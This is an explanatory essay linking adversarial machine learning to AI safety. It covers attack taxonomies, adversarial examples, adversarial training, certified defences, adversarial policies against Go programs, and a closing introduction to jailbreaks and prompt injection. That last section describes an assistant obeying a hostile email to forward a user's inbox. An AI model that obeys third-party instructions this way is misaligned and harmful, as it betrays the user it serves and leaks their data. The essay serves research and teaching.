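# Adversarial machine learning and computer security as a shared research agenda with AI safety

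## What safety and security mean for machine learning

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can make machine-learning systems fail and how to build systems that resist them. It came out of computer security. Researchers demonstrated the earliest poisoning attacks, in 2006 and 2008, on software that generated detection signatures for computer worms and on spam filters. AI safety is the study of how AI systems cause harm, intended or not, and how to prevent it. Much of its early literature, from the mid-2000s on, concerned hypothetical future systems more capable than people. The two fields developed largely separately, and in 2021 the organisers of a workshop at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, were still calling on them to collaborate. They now study many of the same failures but have not agreed on shared names for them.

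The terms matter because people write them into grants and laws. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how academics can campaign for "AI safety" rules, assuming the term covers attackers. Officials who are used to separating safety from security, as people in aviation and nuclear power do, may then draft rules that leave attackers out.

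### How a model is built, and where an attacker can reach it

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules a programmer wrote. Developers collect data, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, the weights, until the model's error on that data, measured by a function called the loss, is low. The weights then usually stay fixed while the model turns inputs into outputs, such as a photograph into the label "stop sign" or a question into an answer. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

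Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained in more stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next fragment in an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the internet. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a much smaller set of good answers that people wrote. Next, people compare alternative answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model by trial and error towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In these later stages the model learns to refuse some requests, such as a request for help in building a weapon. Refusal is therefore learned like the model's other behaviour, not written into its code as a rule, although many developers add filters that screen inputs and outputs.

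Attackers can interfere with almost every part of this process. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the fullest public catalogue of these attacks. Publishers of training sets often distribute a list of web addresses rather than the data itself, so an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and change what developers download. The later training stages may rely on large numbers of human contributors, any of whom could be hostile. A company that builds on another firm's pre-trained model inherits anything that firm, or someone who tampered with the model's files, hid in it. Someone with a model's weights, or with access to a public fine-tuning service, can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

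Once the model is in use, anyone with an account can send it inputs designed to cause errors, or study its outputs for traces of the training data. A less obvious vulnerability arises when a model reads web pages or documents for a user, because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Roughly the same flaw has let attackers insert commands into databases for decades. An attacker can therefore put instructions in a web page that a model will read while working for someone else. If the model is an AI agent, with tools that let it act as well as answer, it may carry out those instructions.

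### Threat models and the attacker's goals

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows, can access and cannot do. Calling a system "secure" without one means very little. For example, a spam filter might work against a sender who sees only which messages get through, but fail against one who has a copy of the filter.

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge, and also by the type of system and the stage at which the attack happens. An attacker might control part of the training data, the weights, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or might only be able to send queries. With generative systems, which produce text or images, an attacker might also control outside material that the model will read.

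A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and works through the ordinary interface. "Gray-box" cases fall in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its weights. The white-box assumption is very strong, and few real attackers meet it for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. Researchers use it anyway to test how a system fares against the worst adversary it could face. NIST's definition of white-box attacks also includes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence in place.

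Security engineers traditionally have three goals. Confidentiality means that people without permission cannot obtain protected information. Integrity means that a system performs its function, and its data stay intact, without unauthorised manipulation. Availability means that legitimate users can get the service when they need it. NIST's taxonomy keeps these goals but calls confidentiality "privacy", because researchers in adversarial machine learning already used that term. Here it covers the theft of a model's weights as well as the exposure of personal records. The taxonomy also matches the main attacks to these goals.

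| Attack | What the attacker does | Goal in NIST's scheme | Typical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example ("evasion") | Alters an input so that the model gets it wrong | Integrity | Inputs, or queries alone |
| Data poisoning | Tampers with training data | Availability if the whole model degrades, integrity if chosen outputs change | Training data |
| Backdoor | Plants behaviour that a trigger sets off | Integrity; in generative systems also privacy and misuse | Training data and later inputs |
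| Model extraction | Copies a model, or learns its secrets, by querying it | Privacy | Queries |
| Membership inference, data extraction | Finds out whether a record was in the training data, or recovers it | Privacy | Queries |
| Energy-latency attack | Sends inputs that waste computation | Availability | Queries |
| Prompt injection by a third party ("indirect") | Hides instructions in material the model reads | Availability, integrity or privacy | Web pages, documents |
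| Jailbreak | Gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse | Misuse | Queries |

The last row differs from the others because a person who jailbreaks a chatbot need not steal anything from its owner or block other users. NIST added a fourth goal, "misuse enablement", for attacks that get round the owner's restrictions on how the system is used, such as those meant to prevent outputs that could harm other people. Qi and colleagues keep the original three goals and classify jailbreaks under integrity, because the attacker has broken the guardrail. Either choice is workable, but NIST's makes the link to AI safety clearer, because the fourth category exists to cover harm to outsiders, which is what safety researchers worry about.

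The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues still excludes design flaws that cause failures with no adversary present, such as plain inaccuracy. It also excludes conventional break-ins. Copying a model's weights from a badly protected server therefore counts as an ordinary cyberattack, while reconstructing them through queries counts as an adversarial machine-learning attack, even though the owner loses the same thing in both cases.

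### What each discipline protects

Qi and colleagues define safety and security by what each protects. Safety limits the harm a system does to its surroundings, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, a chatbot spreading falsehoods or, further in the future, an AI system escaping human control. Security protects the system itself from malicious people, typically by preserving the integrity of the training data and the secrecy of the records in it.

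A failure in one domain can cause a failure in the other. If an attacker tampers with a car's vision system and the car then injures somebody, a security failure has caused a safety failure. This is why the authors claim that security is often a precondition for safety. It is not always one, since many accidents involve no attacker and many successful attacks hurt nobody.

Qi and colleagues also distinguish the two fields by threat model. Security researchers assume an adversary, while safety researchers have mostly studied faults that arise without one, such as a badly specified objective or conditions that the training data did not cover. However, they note that safety work increasingly considers adversaries, particularly in research on existential risk. This second distinction does not always match the first. If a chatbot answers an innocent question by reciting a stranger's telephone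 number from its training data, it has breached confidentiality, which is a security concern, even though nobody attacked it.

The most important practical difference between safety and security is how they frame a problem. Accidents tend to happen at fairly stable rates, so an engineer with enough data can estimate those rates and work on the most common faults. An adversary looks for the weakest point and keeps changing methods, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future attacks.

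If one ordinary input in a million triggers a fault, ten million ordinary queries will produce ten failures on average. A developer might reasonably accept that, depending on how much harm each failure does. But an attacker who knows a triggering input can cause a failure every time, and needs only one query if one failure is enough to do the damage. An attacker who doesn't know a triggering input can look for one by sending random ordinary inputs. The probability of hitting the fault at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ, which is about 63 per cent after a million attempts and 95 per cent after three million. A script can send three million queries if no one limits it, and an attacker with the model's weights can search far more efficiently than by guessing. Making the fault ten times rarer reduces the expected number of accidents from ten to one. It also lengthens the attacker's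 search, but an attacker who finds a triggering input can still cause a failure every time.

Safety and security also differ in their mathematical objectives. Let L(θ, x) be the loss of a model with weights θ on input x. To reduce accidents, a developer chooses θ to make the average of L(θ, x) small over a fixed distribution of inputs that represents ordinary use. To resist attack, the developer chooses θ to make the maximum of L(θ, x) small over every input that the threat model allows. Qi and colleagues point out that ordinary refusal training targets the average. Developers fine-tune the model to refuse a large set of forbidden requests, which lowers the average failure rate on similar requests but does not guarantee anything about a request designed to fall outside the set.

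Security and safety researchers therefore judge defences differently. A single successful adaptive attack is usually enough to discredit a security defence, whereas a safety measure is worth having if it stops most accidents. Qi and colleagues fairly object that critics who cite jailbreaks as proof that refusal training is worthless are judging a safety measure by a security standard. They cite a 2019 result by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich, who found that a defence attackers had already bypassed still gave image classifiers substantial protection against ordinary image corruption. The two aims can also conflict. Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks against it, improves worst-case performance but tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a more secure model can be less safe to use when no one is attacking it.

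### Rival definitions

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues drew the line between safety and security differently from Qi and colleagues. They framed safety as the problem of accidents in machine learning, and acknowledged security as a closely related but separate field. Their concerns included harmful side effects, exploration that does damage while a system is still learning, and the difficulty of supervising a system when human attention is scarce. They were also concerned with unintended solutions, a standard example of which is a robot that is meant to leave a room free of mess but disables its own vision so that it finds none.

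Some writers treat one field as part of the other. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks et al., 2021) includes many security problems, such as resistance to adversarial attack, in AI safety. Joseph Thacker, writing from a security perspective in 2023, made safety a part of AI security. The broad definition of safety has gained some official support. The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, led by Yoshua Bengio, included malicious use among the risks that safety should address. But governments have not been consistent, and Britain has since renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

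In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) seek a sharper distinction between the two, based on intent. They define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and security as withstanding intentional attacks while preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Their best argument is an example from communications. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob repeats the calculation on what he receives, and if the numbers differ, he knows that noise has corrupted the text. The checksum is useless against Eve, who alters messages on purpose, because she can compute a new one for her altered version. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which is computed with a secret key that only she and Bob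 know. Bob wants to detect altered messages in both cases, but the tool he needs depends on whether the changes are accidental or deliberate.

The analogy only partly carries over to machine learning. Cryptographers can prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues note that the widely used learning algorithms have no comparable proofs, and that most defences are used because they appear to work. Machine learning also has no tool that separates safety from security as sharply as a secret key does, and the same techniques keep turning up in both. Lin and colleagues, for example, describe methods for explaining a model's decisions as useful for debugging it and detecting manipulation, but also for showing attackers its weak points.

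Separating safety from security by intent also splits what a developer experiences as one job. Lin and colleagues treat keeping a chatbot from generating inherently harmful instructions as a safety task, and stopping people who jailbreak it to get those instructions as a security task. The developer has one model to train for both tasks, and quite possibly one team to do it.

### Funders and practitioners

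The distinction between safety and security has affected who could apply for research funding in the United States. The National Science Foundation (NSF), with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, planned to spend $20 million over two years through NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The call for proposals covered kinds of safety including robustness, resilience to rare extreme events and safe behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but stated that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". A team could therefore apply to study how a car's camera copes with a sudden downpour, but not how it copes with stickers placed on road signs to fool it. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards under the programme.

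NSF dismissed evaluation on a fixed test set as limited assurance and asked for evidence from realistic "yet appropriately pessimistic" operating environments, so the exclusion did not come from a preference for average cases. Security researchers think similarly, except that they also assume an adversary.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had meanwhile funded research on attacks, which the other programme excluded despite having "safe" in its title. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, sought theory, algorithms and evaluation methods to make learning systems more robust to adversarial attacks. DARPA (2019) announced the programme with the example of an altered stop sign that a vision system read as a 45 mile-per-hour limit, and called the problem an "acute safety challenge". DARPA (2021) used the word "safety" again. Sorting research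 budgets by keyword would therefore misclassify both programmes.

Leaving attackers implicit has caused problems in other fields. The US Food and Drug Administration already required makers of medical devices to manage risk, but in 2014 it still had to issue separate guidance to ensure that they considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues also searched Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 language model and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, never in the sense of attacks on the model. A keyword count is crude evidence, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to style. The distinction is also hard to translate. Chinese (*anquan*) and Russian (*bezopasnost*) each have one word for both ideas, so nuclear negotiators had to specify which they meant.

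People who build machine learning systems also mix up these categories. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Grosse, Backes and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 practitioners and had them draw their systems. Participants often confused attacks on machine learning with threats that have little to do with it, such as someone bypassing an access control. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, who confused safety with security. *Security of Machine Learning*, by Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, summarises a talk in which Kathrin Grosse said that these respondents conflated failures caused by a malicious attacker with benign ones, for example from incomplete training data.

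An engineer usually sees only the wrong prediction and may be unable to tell from it whether someone planned it, so failing to distinguish attacks from other errors does not necessarily show ignorance. Low concern about attacks may also be reasonable. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a later study of practice, suggests that many industrial models are less exposed to attack because their owners give outsiders so little access to them.

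### Three cases that strain the definitions

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations, on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after users had steered it into posting abuse. Qi and colleagues treat the episode as a grey area, because casual users often give a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. Security researchers have been more willing to treat it as a security problem. Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor, in the volume that Biggio and colleagues edited, suggest that Tay may be what drew industry's attention to data poisoning. Under the intent-based definition, whether this was a safety or a security failure depends on the users' motives, and some were malicious while others were merely bored. Under Qi and colleagues' definition it is a safety failure, because the abuse reached the public, and arguably a security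 failure as well. A threat model would have been more useful to Microsoft than either label, because it would have recorded before the launch that anyone on Twitter could write to Tay and that what they wrote could change what it said next. Those two facts were enough to show the risk, whatever the users' motives.

The second case is a jailbroken answer too poor to be dangerous. Critics of jailbreak research have observed that when a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb, the explanation tends to be naive and impractical. On a strict reading of safety, little has gone wrong. Qi and colleagues reply that this is still a security failure, because the attacker broke a guardrail the developer meant to hold. They care about such failures because the same guardrail will be used on more capable models, whose answers may be good. This argument is persuasive as a reason to study guardrails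 now, but weaker as a guide to present risk. A researcher who reports a jailbreak success rate without checking whether the answers would help anyone has measured only the security failure.

DARPA's altered stop sign was an attack, but a teenager spray-painting a sign could accidentally leave a pattern that causes the same misreading and sends the car through the junction. Lin and colleagues would have to call this a safety problem, since the teenager meant to deface a sign and not to deceive a vision system, and NIST's taxonomy would leave it out. Qi and colleagues would count the crash as a safety failure in both cases and as a security failure too in DARPA's. The same repair may well fix both problems, but they require different tests. A road authority that photographs a thousand defaced signs can estimate how often a car will misread one by chance, but it will learn very little about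 what an attacker with tape and a copy of the model's weights could do.

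## Adversarial examples and robustness

An attacker who has a vision model's weights can calculate which changes to an image will mislead the model most, rather than trying changes at random. Researchers call the resulting image an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines the term broadly, as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Much of the literature uses it more narrowly, for a slightly altered version of an input that the model would otherwise get right.

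*Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, 2017) traces the subject back to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues studied how to fool a spam filter. In 2013 Battista Biggio and colleagues fooled neural networks, the models behind most modern AI, by altering inputs after training. That same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make a leading image classifier mislabel a photograph it had classified correctly. This suggested that such classifiers do not recognise objects the way people do. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy showed that an attacker could make these images with one quick calculation. By 2020 the organisers of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, had counted more than 2,000 papers on the subject.

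### Finding the worst small change

Let x be an input with the correct label y, and let L(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ. The attacker adds a change δ to the input and solves

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The attacker's budget, ε, is the maximum allowed size of the change, ‖δ‖. Researchers mostly measure this size with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single input value, or the ℓ₂ norm, which is the straight-line length of the whole change. A common budget for small colour images is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 steps on its 0–255 scale. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, minimises the loss on that label instead.

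Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still labels correctly after the attack. It considers the worst change to each input but averages the results over all test inputs. Gilmer and colleagues also note that finding the exact worst change is NP-hard in general, meaning that no one knows an efficient method that always works. Researchers therefore search for it approximately, and a weak search makes a model look more robust than it is. Many published defences looked robust for this reason until someone tried a better attack.

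A linear model shows how changes this small can matter. Suppose a model multiplies each of 1,000 input values by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results, and labels an image "cat" if the total score is above zero. An attacker lowers each input by 0.01 where the weight is positive and raises it by 0.01 where the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes lower it by 1. An image that scored 0.8 now scores −0.2, so the model no longer labels it "cat".

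Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, with a typical combined effect of 0.001 × √1,000, or about 0.03, roughly a thirtieth of the attacker's. A developer who tests the model with random noise would therefore see hardly any problem. The attacker's advantage also grows with the number of inputs, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000.

Goodfellow argues that neural networks, though not linear overall, are vulnerable because they are "too linear". Training works best when changing a weight has a large, predictable effect on the output, but defence requires that changing an input has a small or unpredictable effect. The 2014 attack, the fast gradient sign method, exploits this linearity by treating the network as linear near x. It sets δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL), where the sign of the gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which changing each input value raises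 the loss. Stronger attacks repeat the calculation in several smaller steps, reducing the total change whenever it exceeds the budget.

This account explains why the errors are easy to find but does not fully explain why networks have them. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Position* that the field has struggled to understand the cause even after a decade of work.

Keeping a model's weights secret gives only limited protection against adversarial examples. An attacker can train a substitute model to mimic the target, compute adversarial examples against the substitute, and send them to the target. Goodfellow calls this a transfer attack. It works because different models often make the same mistakes, even when they are built with different learning methods.

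### Training on attacks

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. The developer chooses weights that minimise the loss after the attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each batch of training images, the developer first attacks the current model to approximate the inner maximum, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Because this changes the model, the developer runs a new attack for the next batch. This takes much more computation than ordinary training. If the attack takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

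Aleksander Madry and colleagues published the best-known version of adversarial training at a 2018 conference. RobustBench's 2020 list compares networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network on the list labelled 94.78 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but none under attack. Madry's network labelled 44.04 per cent correctly under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 87.14 per cent. Four other published defences on the list scored below 2 per cent under attack.

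Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust. It only approximates the worst-case change to each input, so a better attack might find changes that the training missed. Protection against one kind of change also does not reliably extend to another.

### Randomised smoothing

Certified defences do come with a proof. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter set out one called randomised smoothing, which can be wrapped around almost any classifier. The developer adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and takes the commonest answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, independently for each input value. If the commonest class comes up with probability p₁ and the next commonest with probability p₂, no change with an ℓ₂ length below

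R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can alter the answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. A developer who knows only p₁ can assume the worst, which is that a single rival class gets all the remaining votes. Then p₂ = 1 − p₁, and the formula simplifies to R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p₁). With noise of 0.5 and a top-class probability of 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64.

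The proof holds for any classifier. An attacker who moves the input by a distance r also moves the cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the votes cannot change much. They change most if the boundary between the two classes is flat and the attacker moves the input straight towards it. Then the top class's share of the vote falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.3 reduces the share from 90 to about 75 per cent, and a move of 0.64 reduces it to 50 per cent, at which point the rival class can win.

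In practice the developer has to estimate p₁ from a sample of noisy copies, often thousands, so the guarantee holds only with high confidence and each certified answer is slow to compute. The radius is also small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if the attacker spreads a change of length 0.64 evenly over them, each moves by only about 3/255. An attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can make a change of length 1.74, well outside the guarantee. Adding more noise does not necessarily increase the radius, because noisier images are harder to classify. If doubling the noise to 1.0 reduces p₁ to 0.7, the radius falls from 0.64 to 0.52.

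### What robustness costs

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) ranks defences that lack proofs of robustness. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines several attacks that need no tuning for each model. Some use the model's gradients and others use only its outputs. A fixed test cannot replace adaptive attacks, so the organisers restrict the kinds of model they accept and invite outsiders to submit stronger attacks.

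*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary image classifiers. The table lists the most robust model in each category, with accuracy in per cent.

| Images and attacker's budget | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 99.50 | 93.60 | 75.28 |
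| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ 0.5 | 99.50 | 95.51 | 87.28 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), ℓ∞ 8/255 | 96.08 | 75.13 | 44.78 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes), ℓ∞ 4/255 | 91.00 | 78.80 | 62.12 |

Robust accuracy on the first of these tests has risen from Madry's 44 per cent to 75 per cent, but the leading model had already reached 66 per cent by October 2020. All four models in the table date from 2024, and Bunzel found nothing newer on the leaderboard in July 2026. Even the best CIFAR-10 model gets a quarter of the images wrong when an attacker can make changes that most people would barely notice. On unaltered images its error rate is 6.4 per cent, almost thirteen times the best ordinary model's 0.5 per cent.

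These comparisons overstate how much adversarial training itself lowers scores, because the leading ordinary models often have better designs. When Bunzel compared only models with identical architectures, the average drop was between 4 and 14 percentage points, depending on the test. These figures are also approximate, because many of the ordinary models' scores come from published papers instead of new tests under uniform conditions.

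Whether a robust model is worth its lower accuracy on ordinary inputs depends on how often attackers turn up. Gilmer, Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that developers compare models under different assumptions about this. Suppose that a fraction q of inputs come from attackers, and that the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets all of those wrong, as the ordinary network on RobustBench did. Its overall accuracy is then 99.5 × (1 − q), while the robust model's is 93.6 × (1 − q) + 75.28 × q. The robust model is better once q exceeds about 7 per cent. The same calculation gives about 16 per cent for ImageNet and 32 per cent for CIFAR-100. These thresholds assume that all errors are equally bad, so a developer who fears one disastrous attack should switch to the robust model at a much lower q.

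### Fog, blur and unfamiliar places

Researchers who study accidents usually care about input changes that nobody chose. Corruption robustness is a model's accuracy on inputs degraded by things like fog, blur, sensor noise or file compression. Hendrycks and Dietterich built a standard test of it by applying 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity, to ImageNet photographs. The score is an average over the types and levels. RobustBench keeps separate lists of models that do well on corrupted inputs and models that resist attacks.

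Conditions can also change without damaging the input. A car's vision system trained in one country may encounter unfamiliar signs in another, even though its photographs are sharp. There is no original image to measure a distance from, so a budget ε cannot describe the problem. Gilmer and colleagues give other examples without an attacker, such as stop signs blown over by the wind and pedestrians wearing shirts printed with road signs. They also cite an experiment in which moving one object in the background of a picture sometimes made a detector miss or mislabel other objects.

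Resistance to small worst-case changes guarantees little in these cases, because fog or a sideways shift of one pixel can change a pixel's value by far more than 8/255. Good performance under random noise also guarantees little against an attacker, as the smoothing example shows. On a CIFAR-10 image, random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 typically has a total length of about 28. Even if a classifier answers correctly on 90 per cent of such noisy copies, the proof for its smoothed version covers only deliberate changes shorter than 0.64.

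The two kinds of robustness are still connected. In earlier work on an artificial high-dimensional dataset, Gilmer and other colleagues proved that even a small rate of ordinary error means most inputs are close to one the model gets wrong. An attacker could reliably find errors on that dataset even when the model failed on fewer than one ordinary input in 100 million. No one had shown such a tight relationship for real photographs, but the result suggests that reducing ordinary errors and resisting attacks may sometimes be the same task.

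Gilmer and colleagues recommend a test that could serve both fields. The developer trains the model on some families of transformation, such as rotations and added lines, and tests it on others held out of training. This avoids the difficult search for a worst case. It is also closer to what accident researchers want to know, although it would not show whether the model can withstand a determined attacker.

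### Superhuman Go programs

One hope is that models will become robust as they become more capable. Early image classifiers made many mistakes even without an attacker, so their failures under attack might simply have reflected poor understanding. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move.

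The attack was an adversarial policy, a way of playing designed to make one particular opponent play badly. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and could not otherwise alter the board or KataGo's view of it. During training, KataGo stayed fixed, and the attacker could feed any position to its network and read the output but could not see the weights.

Wang and colleagues trained a randomly initialised network on games against KataGo, using only their own program's moves. When that program searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The program first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as it began to win.

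The first adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early under the scoring rules used for computer Go. Because these wins could be attributed to a quirk of the rules, the researchers barred KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result, and then trained a new adversary.

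The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, and KataGo then fails to prevent the capture of the ring. This adversary won all 1,048 test games against KataGo without search and 95.7 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo plays much better than any human at that level of search. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72 per cent. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

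The adversary loses to human amateurs, so its success against KataGo comes from a specific flaw in KataGo and not from greater skill. Other superhuman Go programs have the same flaw, and human experts have learned to exploit it without computer help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to defend the Go program KataGo against adversarial attacks. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to the program's training games. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained an adversary and then trained KataGo to beat it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes a board mainly through local patterns, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended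 program.

| Defence | Visits per move by the defended program | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo's added positions, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo's added positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 91 per cent came from an adversary that used a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. The other adversaries in the table used variations on the ring. People find these variations equally easy to handle, but training on one did not reliably protect the programs against the next.

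The defences had some effect. After nine rounds the program almost always beat the adversaries it had trained against, and the new adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Finding the attacks in those rounds took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. But each time, Tseng and colleagues found a new strategy that worked, in some cases with about 5 per cent of the computation that had gone into the defended program.

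Go should have been an easy place to achieve robustness, because the programs far outplay people, the attacker can only make legal moves, and a better defence does not inherently mean worse play. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that high capability alone does not make a system robust, but weaker evidence about how hard robustness will be to achieve elsewhere. All the programs learned mainly by playing against copies of themselves. Tseng and colleagues suspect this caused the vulnerabilities, because a copy has the same blind spots. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or updating the program while an attacker is still probing it, but tested neither.

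### Do real attackers make tiny changes?

The Go adversaries had to follow the rules of the game, but their moves didn't have to resemble normal play. Gilmer and colleagues argue that most real attackers have similar freedom, and that the case for treating research on small changes to inputs as security research is weak. In nearly every defence paper they surveyed, the attacker received a randomly chosen input and could change it only slightly.

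Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that someone would want to attack and where the attack had to be indistinguishable from an ordinary input. They found no convincing example. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match needs to keep it watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen without viewers minding. A spammer can write a message from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

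They particularly criticize the altered stop sign, perhaps the most common example in the field. An attacker who wants to make self-driving cars crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any weather and from any angle. Designers of self-driving cars must allow for missing signs anyway.

Gilmer and colleagues call the random search described earlier the test set attack. It uses ordinary, unmodified inputs, and adversarial training can make it easier. On the CIFAR-10 figures above, the attacker would need about 200 attempts on average against the best ordinary model but only about 16 against the most robust one.

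The paper also reports a test of the strongest defence then available for recognising handwritten digits, a model that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. Other researchers had failed to break it within those limits. When Gilmer and colleagues instead made large changes to the background and left the digit legible, the model's accuracy fell to zero. They also drew a line across each image at a random angle, using no knowledge of the model, and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error.

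Defenders of the small-change problem reply that it was never meant to describe real attackers. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to harder ones. Rando and colleagues call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. An invisible change leaves a picture's content intact, so a classifier that withstands every content-preserving change must withstand invisible ones too. They add that even this toy problem remains largely unsolved, and that a field that cannot solve a precisely stated problem has little hope of solving vaguer ones.

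This is a good reason to keep the problem as a test, but progress on the test does not reliably indicate progress on security. Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, acknowledge that the best solutions are trained directly for the chosen measure and do not seem to generalise to other kinds of attack. The condition is also necessary only for the classifier, and a system can be secure even if its classifier is weak. For example, a voice assistant that tells its owner whenever it receives a command is harder to abuse with hidden sounds, even if those sounds easily fool its speech recognition.

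The small limit on how much an attacker may change an input does give researchers a common way to compare results, and they have not found a good replacement for it in work on language models. Almost any text might get a chatbot to produce something harmful, so researchers usually place no limit on what the attacker may write. Rando and colleagues accept that this is closer to real security, but argue that it has made attacks harder to search for and defences harder to compare.

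## Jailbreaks and prompt injection in language models

A user jailbreaks a chatbot by finding a wording that makes it do something its developer trained it to refuse, such as explaining how to produce a nerve agent. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by placing instructions in text that the model reads. For example, a user asks an AI assistant to summarise the day's email, and one message tells the assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The assistant does so, and the user, who has done nothing wrong, may never find out.

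*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two attackers, a malicious user and a malicious third party, and notes that the third party may face stricter constraints. A user attempting a jailbreak can type anything, however odd it looks, while a third party who sends a hostile email controls only that email, has to guess what else the assistant will read, and usually wants the user not to notice.

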